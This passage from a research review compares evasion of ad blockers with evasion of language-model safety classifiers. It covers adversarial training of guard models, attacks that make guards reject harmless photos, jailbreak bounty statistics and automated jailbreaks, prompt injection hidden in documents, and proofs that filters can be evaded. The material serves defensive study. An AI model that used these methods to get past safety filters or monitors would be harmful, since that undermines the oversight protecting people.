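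The table shows how often the classifiers were right about texts that an attacker had altered with synonyms.

| Text | No special training | Trained on misspellings | Trained on synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |

Training on misspellings helped in all three cases, but training on synonyms helped much more. Misspellings are quicker to produce, but Dyrmishi and colleagues found that using four times as many misspelled examples did not close the gap. They also found that the misspelled examples clustered in a small part of the classifier's internal space, while the synonym examples were more spread out.

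Training classifiers on one synonym attack protected them about equally well against another, but the best classifiers still got more than half of the altered texts wrong.

### A guard model trained against changing attacks

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, used realistic disguises and kept changing them during training. They started from Qwen3Guard, which did best in Young's test but was easy to evade with attacks adapted to it. An automated attack that used only the model's verdicts got 99.7% of the harmful prompts in one benchmark past it, with an average of 2.7 queries. A second language model checked that each disguised prompt kept its harmful meaning, but nobody checked whether a chatbot could still give a useful answer to it.

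The training had 20 rounds:

1. The attack program disguised harmful and harmless prompts, trying to make the current guard model misclassify them. It had up to 20 attempts at each prompt.
2. Another language model removed any prompt whose meaning had changed.
3. The researchers trained the guard model on 250 disguised prompts together with the 250 originals.
4. The attack program updated its methods, and the next round began with the newly trained guard model.

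Nine out of ten training prompts were harmless, because the guard model might otherwise learn to treat any elaborate prompt as an attack. When Qi and colleagues left the disguised harmless prompts out of training, the model accepted 59% of the harmless prompts in one difficult test, down from 80%. When they left out all harmless prompts, it accepted 25%.

The finished guard model caught 95.0% of harmful prompts on average across nine benchmarks, compared with 84.7% for Qwen3Guard. A model trained on the same number of examples from a fixed collection of disguises caught 89.6%, so about half of the improvement came from training on disguised prompts and the other half from generating new ones as the guard model changed.

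The guard model beat the next-best one by the widest margin on a collection of jailbreaks found in public use. The attack program had also gathered methods from public sources, so the guard model may have trained on similar ones. Qi and colleagues ran a better test with 30 attack methods from families they had kept out of the training. These got 54% of prompts past an early version of the guard model and 26% past the final one. But nobody had adapted these prompts to the guard model, so an attacker who could try again would probably succeed more often. Newly developed attacks also continued to get through. One later version of the attack program succeeded 84% of the time against the early guard model.

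Adversarial training did much less to protect ad blockers from YOPO. Part of the difference comes from how the tests were run. Shin and colleagues computed a new attack against each retrained blocker, while the 95.0% and 26% above come from prompts that were not adapted.

Another, more basic reason may be that guard models see more of their input than AdGraph does. AdGraph reduces each request to a few dozen numbers, and an altered ad can have nearly the same numbers as a harmless request. Training cannot teach a classifier to separate two requests that look identical to it. A guard model reads the whole prompt, and a disguised prompt must still contain enough of the request for a chatbot to understand it. A capable enough guard model can therefore learn to recognise the request too.

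### Making guard models reject harmless input

An attacker may also want a guard model to block something harmless, just as publishers plant honeypots for ad blockers to block. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of attack on guard models that read images together with text. In their scenario, the attacker slightly alters ordinary photos and posts them online. Other people download the photos and use them in requests to an AI service, whose guard model rejects the requests.

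Shi and colleagues describe this threat as unexplored, but *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) had already used false alarms to block legitimate text requests. Its attacker inserted a trigger into the user's software or tampered with the guard model's training. A user could find and remove the trigger by inspecting the software's configuration files, but a photo contains nothing obvious to inspect.

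The attacker can't know what people will ask about a photo, so the alteration has to work with any request. The ad network in Tramèr and colleagues' tests had a similar problem, because one change had to work on pages it didn't control. Shi and colleagues had full access to the guard model and used projected gradient descent to make each photo's internal representation resemble those of many unsafe images instead of just one.

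The attack succeeded against the four guard models in 76% to 86% of attempts when it could change each colour value by up to 16/255, and in 70% to 81% with half that limit. These attempts used realistic requests that the attack had not been optimised for. The attacker could also choose which violation the guard model reported. In one test, a guard model labelled about 80% of the harmless photos as violent crime, which could matter if a service suspends users for repeated violations.

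Shi and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, based on sample pictures and a computed measure of similarity. Their main limit on the changes is four to eight times the one Tramèr and colleagues used to hide single ads from neural networks, so some people might notice them in plain areas of a photo.

Photos made to fool one guard model fooled the others less than 4% of the time, so the attacker has to know which model a service uses and have a copy of it. A service could stop most of these false alarms by rejecting an image only when two different guard models flag it, unless the attacker optimised for both. However, this would also let through any harmful image that either model missed.

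Ordinary image processing helps less. Against one guard model, at the lower limit, the attack succeeded 78% of the time without processing, 71% after JPEG compression and 61% after smoothing. Shi and colleagues had not designed the photos to survive these steps, but an attacker who knew about the processing could include it in the optimisation.

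## What must stay the same in a web page and in a prompt

The photos that Shi and colleagues altered had to look ordinary, because other people would use them. Someone who writes a prompt for their own use can make it as strange as they like, provided the model's answer helps them. A publisher who disguises an ad has to leave the whole page looking and working as before.

These differences suggest that constraints on a web page mainly make an evasion harder to find, because many changes would break the page or leave the ad blocked. An attacker can write almost anything in a prompt but may get a poor answer, so the constraints there seem mainly to limit how useful a successful evasion is. This pattern holds for A4 and many jailbreaks, but not for some trackers, the strongest jailbreaks or instructions hidden in documents.

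### The four constraints side by side

The table applies Pierazzi and colleagues' four constraints to a publisher who wants a particular ad shown and to a person who wants a harmful question answered.

| Constraint | Web page | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Add hidden elements or change addresses, but rarely remove anything | Rewrite, split or replace any part |
| Preserved semantics | The same ad loads and the same page works | The answer is still useful, whatever the prompt now means |
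| Plausibility | Visitors notice nothing unusual | Often no human reader |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Survives decoding of addresses and removal of idle hidden elements | Survives normalisation of the text |

Attackers mostly add things to web pages. *A4* never lowers a count, and Siby and colleagues did not let their attacker delete content that a page needs. Deletion is risky because a script elsewhere on the page may depend on the deleted element. But additions stand out on a page with few elements, so *A4* advises publishers who want to evade ad blockers to keep their pages complex.

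No part of a prompt has to survive. Its writer can delete every word and start again, or spread the request over several messages.

Changes to text also tend to have fewer side effects than changes to code. Pierazzi and colleagues compare eleven attacks, including their own, and list side-effect features for those on JavaScript and Android apps but not for the one on text. An attacker can swap one word for another without adding anything else, whereas a new call in an app needs valid parameters. If the text has to stay grammatical, however, a swap can have side effects too, because making a noun plural may require changing the verb.

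### The same input or the same result

When a publisher changes a page to evade an ad blocker, the ad must still load, and the menus and forms around it must still work. Most of these requirements are either met or not, and the publisher can tell which by opening the page.

An attacker can change the meaning of a prompt as long as the model still works out what the attacker wants and provides it. Participants in Anthropic's 2025 bounty program did this by rewording questions until they seemed harmless, and other attackers did it by splitting a request into pieces that each meant something different from the whole.

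An answer is harder to check than a page. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that people without expertise struggle to judge whether instructions for building a bomb would work. Researchers often use a language model as the judge, but an attack may fool the judge as well as the filter. The test also becomes circular if a service filters answers with the same model that researchers use as the judge, because every answer that gets through will count as safe.

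### Who looks at the altered input

Shin and colleagues note that a website may employ people who check pages before publication and remove code that looks abnormal. This is one reason their attack copies elements already on the page instead of inserting hundreds of empty ones.

A prompt typed into a chatbot may have no human reader except its author. In that case, an automated search can use prompts that look like nonsense, and such searches typically produced them when Rando and colleagues wrote their paper.

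### Cleaning up pages and text

Preprocessing could undo parts of the published attacks on ad blockers. The 2020 version of A4 disguised advertising words in an address by writing their letters as HTML character codes. AdGraph did not decode these, so it no longer found the words. *A4* recommends that ad blockers parse addresses more carefully and clean up more of their input. YOPO puts some of its text after the # sign in an address. A blocker could delete everything after that sign from its own copy of the address without affecting the page.

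Hidden elements are harder for a blocker to deal with. Zhu and colleagues suggest putting the instruction that hides them in a separate style sheet, so that scanning the elements alone doesn't reveal that they are hidden. Ordinary pages also hide menus and pop-ups until a visitor opens them. Many trackers load as invisible images, so a blocker that ignored everything hidden would miss them.

An ad blocker could ignore only hidden elements that request no files and run no scripts. Attackers would then have to add elements that request files or run scripts. Siby and colleagues' attacker already adds images and scripts, which they note requires extra network requests.

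For prompts, the closest equivalent is text normalisation, which converts variants of a character to a standard form and can remove invisible characters. It can undo disguises that rely on unusual characters, but it doesn't affect a request reworded in ordinary language. Pierazzi and colleagues warn that features which preprocessing can remove are usually the first to change when developers improve a model. If so, rewording should work for longer than unusual characters.

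Attackers who know about preprocessing can also exploit it. Pierazzi and colleagues cite image-scaling attacks, in which a picture turns into a different one when software shrinks it. The danger arises whenever a filter checks one version of the input and the system behind it uses another. A service that normalises text for its filter should therefore give the model the same normalised text, although this may damage text such as mathematics, where unusual characters carry meaning.

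### Attackers with a given input and attackers who choose one

Pages and prompts differ partly in where the attacker starts. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguish five types of attacker. Two have to start from an input they did not choose, and the other three can start from any input. The last column of the table adds the closest case from ad blocking or language models.

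| What the attacker must produce | Starting input | Gilmer and colleagues' example | Closest case here |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change nobody can detect | Given | None found | Tiny pixel changes to an ad |
| A change that preserves the content | Given | A pirated boxing broadcast | A disguised ad request on an existing page |
| Anything that looks genuine | Chosen | A voice command hidden in a TV advertisement | An instruction hidden in a document |
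| Anything with the required content | Chosen | Spam or malware | A jailbreak for one particular question |
| Anything at all | Chosen | Unlocking a stolen phone | Any prompt that draws a harmful answer |

Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing example of a real system whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes, even though most research on defences assumed such attackers. Many attackers benefit from subtlety, but if a subtle change fails they can try an obvious one. Tramèr and colleagues changed colour values by only a few steps out of 255 when attacking visual ad detectors, but an advertiser could accept a visible change or design a new ad.

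How much of the input must stay the same depends on the audience. Someone pirating a sports broadcast has to get the video past software that recognises copyrighted material, and may crop the picture or film it from a television screen. Viewers notice the changes but don't mind, because they want to see the match. Gilmer and colleagues describe these viewers as colluding with the attacker. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot for their own use is both the attacker and the audience.

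Gilmer and colleagues also tested an attacker who has to preserve only the content. They used a classifier of handwritten digits that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They left each digit and its immediate surroundings alone but allowed any change to the rest of the background. People could still read the digits, but the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the classifier, after a median of six tries.

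An attacker who can choose the input may not have to disguise anything. Every classifier makes some mistakes on ordinary inputs, so the attacker can keep submitting different ones until something gets through. AdGraph missed about 13% of ads when nobody was attacking it, but this helps an advertiser only if its own ad is among them. Someone with a harmful question can try different wording. Earlier research on spam made the same distinction between a spammer who wants to get any message through and one who has a particular message to deliver.

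### When text has to keep its meaning

Some people who try to evade text filters are as constrained as a publisher. Someone who posts an insult, for example, wants readers to understand it. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, list four constraints that may apply to altered text:

- **Semantics:** the text keeps its meaning.
- **Grammaticality:** the changes introduce no grammatical errors.
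- **Overlap:** most of the characters stay the same.
- **Non-suspicion:** readers don't suspect that anyone has altered the text.

Which of these apply depends on the attacker's purpose. A student trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs correct grammar. Someone distributing a pirated PDF doesn't need to hide the changes, because readers know about them and care only about the content. What looks suspicious also depends on the setting, since a sentence that is normal in a child's homework may look odd in an academic paper.

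Morris and colleagues examined two programs that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier misjudges whether a review is positive. The programs' developers had reported high success rates, but many of the altered reviews no longer meant the same thing. In one, "riveting" had become "baffling". On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant agreeing that the meaning was preserved, people gave the first program's texts an average of 3.28 and the second's 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors than in the original in 50% of the first program's texts and 32% of the second's.

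The researchers then tightened one program's rules to match human judgement without changing its search method. Its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Very small changes could still succeed. In one dismissive film review, changing "film" to "films" made the classifier call it positive.

Here the constraints limited the search, just as they do on a web page. But the large fall may be due more to the use of programs that swap single words than to the nature of text in general. Qi and colleagues' attack on the guard model Qwen3Guard also had to keep each prompt's harmful meaning, yet 99.7% of the prompts got through. The two studies used different classifiers and checks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that having to preserve the meaning limits an attacker much less when the attacker can rewrite whole sentences.

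Morris and colleagues' work also shows why comparing success rates across studies is risky. One of the two programs had the higher published success rate, and its developers' results suggested that it searched better. But when Morris and colleagues gave both programs the same constraints, the other program's search method was more successful. Success rates of 81% on web pages and 90% on prompts would therefore show that prompts are easier to disguise only if the two attacks had to preserve comparable things.

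### Attacks with no natural limit

Tests of jailbreaks usually impose none of these constraints. Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models have no natural limit, because any input might produce a harmful answer. In research on images, a rule such as "change no pixel by more than 8/255" keeps each altered image close to the original. A classifier that passes such a test isn't necessarily secure, but the shared rule lets researchers compare defences. Researchers haven't agreed on an equivalent rule for prompts.

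Attackers of language models can also damage more of the system. Rando and colleagues note that someone with access to a model's weights can retrain it or remove parts of it, and needs to preserve only the harmful information they want. A publisher could not accept a page where the ad loads but nothing else works.

Without a limit on the input, it is unclear what should count as a successful attack. For example, a user can supply a harmful text and ask the model to repeat it. This requires no search and produces a harmful answer, but the attack has no value because the user learns nothing new.

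The search is hard even without constraints, because gradients are a poor guide to changing text and there are too many possible prompts to try them all. Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that people still found stronger attacks than software did. A year later, the automated attack Boundary Point Jailbreaking got more prompts past Anthropic's classifiers than the best hand-written attack did.

### Does the constraint limit the search or the value?

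A4 most clearly shows how constraints limit the search. They made it longer but rarely impossible. A4's success rate rose from 33% after one round to 81% after up to twenty. More than four fifths of the successes took five rounds or fewer, so about 65% of all the requests had got through by the fifth round.

Siby and colleagues' search was slower, taking a median of 29 minutes per page and more than an hour on 39% of pages, even though they had left out the largest ones. They expect an attacker's costs to grow in proportion to this computing time.

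Hidden elements that help an ad get past a blocker don't make the ad less persuasive. A jailbreak can get past a safety classifier and still fail if its disguise makes the model's answer worse. For example, elaborate ciphers often got past Anthropic's classifiers but made the models' answers much less accurate.

Trackers are the main exception among web pages. A tracker that randomises an identifier to hide it from WebGraph also hides it from the tracker's partner. Meta's server-side tracking was less accurate than its tracking in the browser. These losses resemble a jailbreak tax, because the tracker gets past the filter but yields less information.

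An evasion is also less valuable if it breaks the page, since visitors may leave. The search for changes that evade the filter is not always slow, because YOPO can reuse one set of changes on many pages.

The strongest jailbreaks are exceptions for the opposite reason. Boundary Point Jailbreaking barely reduced accuracy, so that loss gave almost no protection. The remaining protection was the difficulty of finding a working attack, which took even the most successful participants in Anthropic's bounty programs many hours.

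Instructions hidden in a document resemble the web page even more closely. The attacker wants someone else to give the document to a language model, which may then follow the instructions. If that person reads the document first, they must not notice anything odd. Like Shi and colleagues' altered photos, the instructions have to work whatever the person asks the model. They must also survive any software that extracts or cleans the text. These requirements restrict what the attacker can write, but the instructions don't have to be in a cipher that makes the model less capable, so a successful attack may lose little of its value.

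Gilmer and colleagues' example of a voice-assistant command hidden in a voicemail or television advertisement shows when this constraint applies. The attacker needs to disguise the command only if someone is listening and the device doesn't confirm it aloud, because a spoken confirmation would reveal it anyway. Similarly, an attacker has less need to hide instructions in a document that no person will read before the model acts on it. The attacker may also write the whole document, which leaves far more freedom than disguising an ad on an existing page.

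These exceptions all arise because an attacker can often choose whether to accept a loss of value or keep searching for an evasion that avoids it. In YOPO, the attacker can set how much weight to give evasion relative to the penalty for each change.

To make that choice, the attacker has to be able to tell a good result from a bad one. A publisher who sees that an altered page's menu has stopped working can try another change, so having to keep the page working makes the search longer. A novice who asks a jailbroken model about chemistry may not recognise a wrong answer, which makes the evasion less useful. A trained chemist could spot the error and keep trying other jailbreaks until one didn't make the model's answers worse.

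## What attackers of each filter control, see and risk

A chemist who can spot a wrong answer from a language model benefits only if the service allows another attempt, whereas an advertiser can test a disguised ad on its own copy of a blocker as many times as it likes.

### Who controls the input

The ad network writes the ad and its scripts, and the publisher writes most of the rest of the page. Neither can change the visitor's browser. These companies can do more by working together, as when a publisher lets a tracker use one of its subdomains.

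An ad network decides exactly what its ad looks like, so it can adjust anything the blocker examines in the ad. It needs a publisher to show the ad, but a publisher that has sold the space does not object to showing it. A user writing a prompt needs no partner, but a safety classifier that reads answers examines text the model wrote. The user can change that text only by instructing the model differently, and the model may misunderstand the instructions. It may also refuse, because developers train models to decline harmful requests in addition to using classifiers.

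People who install an ad blocker want it to work and may report an ad that gets through. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot has no reason to report it, so the developer has to find out some other way.

Text planted in a document for a language model to read is more like an ad in an iframe. Its author controls one part of the input and usually can't see the user's request. But a browser normally stops a script in an iframe from changing the page around it, while a language model reads the document and the user's instructions as one text, so one planted sentence can affect the whole answer. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre for the point that software can enforce a boundary between instructions and data in some other injection attacks, but a language model has no such boundary.

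A defender can sometimes stop an attack without recognising the planted text. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a ban on specified actions without error if it sees every action and can stop each one. If a planted sentence tells an assistant to send a file to a stranger, the monitor only has to stop the assistant from sending files to unapproved addresses. This doesn't help when the harm is in the assistant's answer, because the monitor must then judge the text before delivering it.

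### What attackers can learn about the filter

An attacker's access depends mainly on whose computer runs the filter.

| | Blocker in the browser | Open guard model | Hosted classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the attacker get a copy? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can the attacker see scores? | Yes, by inspecting the copy | Yes | Only if the service reveals them |
| How many queries are possible? | Unlimited | Unlimited | As many as the service permits |
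| Can the owner log the attempts? | No | No, if the attacker uses a copy | Yes |
| Can the owner ban the attacker? | No | Only from the live service | Yes |

A blocker that runs on a server, as Siby and colleagues intended for WebGraph, belongs in the last column. A copy of an open guard model helps an attacker mainly if the service uses the same model, as with Shi and colleagues' altered photos.

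The owner of a hosted classifier can also change it at any time. Rando and colleagues point out that companies often update their models without saying so, which makes results hard to reproduce. An update may also stop a jailbreak from working before attackers have finished using it. But a hosted service has many parts that can fail. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could create effective jailbreaks even if the classifier made no mistakes.

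Hiding the scores does not stop every automated search. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that an automated attack using only yes-or-no feedback, run from accounts exempt from bans, got past classifiers at Anthropic and OpenAI.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. It also reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, although every system tested eventually failed. The comparison covers whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of having a copy of the filter. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can also leave out the filter instead of evading it.

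### 113,000 queries and 100,000 verdicts

Participants in Anthropic's bounty program found two high-risk vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier in 226,000 queries, or one per 113,000. Shin and colleagues used 100,000 of an ad blocker's verdicts to train the surrogate for YOPO. The closeness of these figures doesn't show that the two filters are about equally hard to evade, because the first is the average number of queries per vulnerability found and the second is the size of a training set.

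The 100,000 verdicts came from running a blocker on requests from ordinary websites. None of these requests was an attempt at evasion, and a program could collect all the verdicts without anyone watching. The queries in the bounty program came from people trying to get past the classifier.

Attackers also got different results from their queries. With 100,000 verdicts, Shin and colleagues could compute one set of changes that got most ads past AdGraph. Each language-model vulnerability was one jailbreak that worked on most of the test questions. The figure of 113,000 queries per vulnerability is an average over all participants, including those who found nothing, so one person who sent that many might find several or none.

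Shin and colleagues chose to collect 100,000 verdicts, but YOPO needed only about 5,000 to succeed half the time. Once they had a surrogate, they could compute effective changes from as few as 40 sample ads. The bounty figure, by contrast, was measured, but it rests on only two discoveries. If each query had the same independent chance of success, the 95% confidence interval would run from about one vulnerability per 31,000 queries to one per 930,000.

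Cunningham and colleagues counted 226,000 queries, including only those from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused. They used this threshold to exclude people who were using the program's free access for other purposes, but some of the counted queries may still have been harmless experiments.

The 5% rule also indicates how conspicuous attackers are. The exchange classifier refused 0.038% of real traffic, so even a participant who barely met the rule was refused over 130 times as often as the average user. At that rate, 113,000 queries would leave 5,650 refusals in the logs. Outside a bounty program, Anthropic could close such an account long before its owner found a way past the classifier. An attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, but would have to obtain those accounts and keep them from looking related.

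The participants didn't pay for their queries either, because Anthropic gave them credits. A real attacker would have to pay and might lose their account, so the bounty figure probably understates the cost of finding a jailbreak with the same methods. Better methods could reduce that cost, as the expert attackers outside the program showed against a later design.

Even among safety classifiers, the number of queries an attacker needs depends on what the attack has to achieve. Qi and colleagues' attack on Qwen3Guard needed only a few queries per prompt, but it didn't have to get a useful answer from a chatbot.

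### What each side stands to lose

An ad network earns money from large numbers of page views, so an attack that works on 1% of them is almost worthless. A person seeking harmful information may need only one answer and can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Building a weapon takes more than one answer, but someone who finds a universal jailbreak can keep using it until the developer notices.

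An attack that can be used more times is also worth more work. An ad network can't spend long on a single ad, but a person might spend 100 hours on one jailbreak that gets a model to answer most questions in a domain.

An ad network loses little when a disguise fails, because the blocker hides an ad it would have hidden anyway. It can lose more if the disguise breaks the page. A person who misuses a hosted model risks losing their account, and may also act on a wrong answer.

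The two filters' mistakes also affect different people. An ad blocker that misses an ad or breaks a page inconveniences the person who installed it, who can switch it off for that site. A safety classifier's false alarms inconvenience its users, but an attack it misses may harm people who have never used the service, so the company can't let each user decide whether to run the classifier.

Amer and colleagues give a simple lower limit for the harm to expect from missed attacks:

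expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the share of uses that come from attackers, σ is the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden answer past the filter, and λ is the least harm that such an answer causes. Suppose α is one in a million and σ is one in 1,000. A billion queries would then include one successful attack on average. Tests on ordinary traffic would almost certainly miss it, and whether it is tolerable depends on λ. A classifier that refused 0.05% of the same billion queries would interrupt 500,000 of them.

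For an ad blocker, α may be large if many ad networks use disguises, but λ is only the annoyance or loss of privacy from one more ad or tracker. Users can therefore learn most of what they need to know from the share of ads that get through. A safety classifier's average error rate is a much poorer measure of the harm it allows, because a few attackers who choose their prompts carefully may cause nearly all of that harm.

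### The argument that no filter can judge meaning reliably

A filter has to use little enough compute to run on everything, so it is usually much smaller than the model it protects. This is risky because the larger model may be able to decode disguised inputs that the filter can't.

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argued that even a powerful filter can't reliably judge text by its meaning. Their first argument uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, which implies that no single procedure can determine from the code of every possible program whether its behaviour is forbidden. A filter for a model that writes programs will therefore misjudge some of them. The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones, but Glukhov and colleagues cite the long struggle to detect computer viruses as evidence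 that the practical problem is similar.

The second argument also covers answers of limited length. Suppose the user and the model share a code in which an ordinary soup recipe stands for something harmful. A filter that reads only the answer can't rule this out. Glukhov and colleagues require the filter to treat a coded text as harmful whenever its recipient can decode it. Any text could be code for a forbidden one, so a filter that met this requirement would have to block everything or nothing.

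The proof assumes that the model can correctly apply any code the user describes. Its requirement is also extremely strict, since it treats even harmless text, such as a soup recipe, as suspect. A filter could fail this requirement and still stop nearly all the harmful answers people actually ask for.

Trackers that encrypt an identifier to hide it from WebGraph would exploit the same weakness. Advertisers can't encrypt the ad itself, because visitors have to understand it without a key.

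Glukhov and colleagues add that a user may get harmless parts in separate conversations and assemble them into something harmful. Even a filter that permits only two different answers lets through one bit each time, so enough answers could convey anything. But a page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits per character, would take 24,000 answers, and a hosted service could notice such a pattern. A user who combines larger parts has to know how they fit together. Because of this risk, Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring, instead of relying on a better classifier.

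Amer and colleagues state more precisely when a filter can avoid all mistakes. If a model can produce any finite text, an algorithm must be able to decide whether each text breaks the rules. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases but not for a ban on every program that would ever take a harmful action. If answers have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle. This doesn't contradict Glukhov and colleagues' second argument, because there the forbidden texts depend on what the recipient can decode, so they don't form a fixed list.

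NIST has published a proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that no fixed set of guardrails withstands every adaptive prompt. NIST concludes that organisations should keep monitoring and updating their systems. This is easier with a hosted classifier, because its owner can see the new attacks.

### Whether a filter can be weaker than the model

A perfect filter might exist and still be too slow to use. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study this problem of cost. Their main theorem concerns filters that read prompts, and it rests on four assumptions:

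- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- Its designers can query the model while training the filter, but the filter can't use the model's internal workings.
- It must let innocent prompts through, and there are many different innocent prompts.
- Time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve, even for someone with many computers. The best-known kind asks for

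r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The solver squares r, takes the remainder and repeats this t times. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so extra computers don't help. The maker knows the two primes and can use them to take a shortcut.

With the primes 5 and 11, n is 55. If r is 2 and t is 10, the solver needs ten squarings to reach the answer, 16. The maker first divides the exponent, 2^10 or 1,024, by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40 and keeps the remainder, 24. Computing 2^24 mod 55 takes only five multiplications and also gives 16. If t were a billion, the solver would need a billion squarings, while the maker would need a few thousand multiplications even for the very large n that cryptographers use.

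In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request with the answer to such a puzzle, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an innocent-looking prompt. The filter can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one because, unlike the model, it doesn't have time to solve the puzzle and decrypt the request. Ball and colleagues conclude that for any varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model for which some attacker can evade every filter of this kind.

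Ball and colleagues designed the model in the proof to find and solve hidden puzzles, so the theorem doesn't show that any model in use today behaves like this. They acknowledge that the design may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them. Their example is a 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts that took more than $60 million. The theorem is a good reason not to promise that a small filter can protect every possible model, but it is weak evidence about how often a small filter fails on real ones.

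Ball and colleagues also prove versions in which the filter may run longer than the model. In these, the attacker needs help in the form of a key built into the model, either a secret key that the two share or a public key that the attacker can use. Publishers often help ad networks, but a language model's developer has no reason to build in such a key. Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them.

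The main theorem would not apply to a filter as capable as the model, but Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted model at all, and how to make sure the filter itself is safe. Their objection is weaker for a filter that only answers yes or no, because even a very capable one gives an attacker little to misuse, and its developer can train it for that one task. But running a second large model on every conversation could still roughly double the computing needed.

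### What reading answers or activations changes

A plain answer is easy to read even when the request for it was disguised. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are simple to build when harmful answers are easy to recognise. An exchange classifier can flag clear instructions for making a weapon however the user asked for them.

Ball and colleagues' theorem on output filters covers answers whose harm is hard to recognise. It relies on a judge of harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that this separation is necessary because a judge that could be computed would itself be a filter. The proof hides the harmful content in the answer behind another puzzle, which even a filter that runs longer than the model doesn't have time to solve. Plain instructions for a weapon are easy to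 recognise as harmful. Ball and colleagues' own example, a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers, is closer to what the theorem covers.

Glukhov and colleagues' second argument is also weaker against a filter that reads the prompt with the answer, because the prompt may explain the code used in the answer. They acknowledge that their strict result wouldn't apply to such a filter. The filter would still misjudge some programs, and it couldn't tell that a user was collecting individually harmless parts in separate conversations.

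If the model has to decode a request before answering it, a filter that probes the model's activations can use the result without repeating the work. Such a probe can be tiny and still benefit from everything the larger model has computed. Ball and colleagues' theorems don't cover this case, because they concern filters without access to the model's internals.

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) similarly argues for reading internal states, because planted instructions take effect inside the model before an external filter sees any answer. The delay matters most for an agent, which may have acted by then. If the model only writes text, the filter can still withhold it.

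A probe that reads a model's activations may still fail to find the decoded request in them. Anthropic's probe worked best when it read every layer of the model, but it still missed some recorded attacks. Glukhov and colleagues did not study such methods, but expected their reliability to be hard to guarantee. Amer and colleagues warn that a detector's past successes don't show that it will catch unanticipated forms of deception.

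An ad blocker could gain a similar advantage by following information inside the browser, which handles a tracker's identifier before a script encrypts it. Siby and colleagues warned that this would slow the browser down severely. A probe that reads a language model's activations adds almost no computation, but only someone who runs the model has access to them. A company that rents a model through another firm's service usually sees only the prompts and answers.
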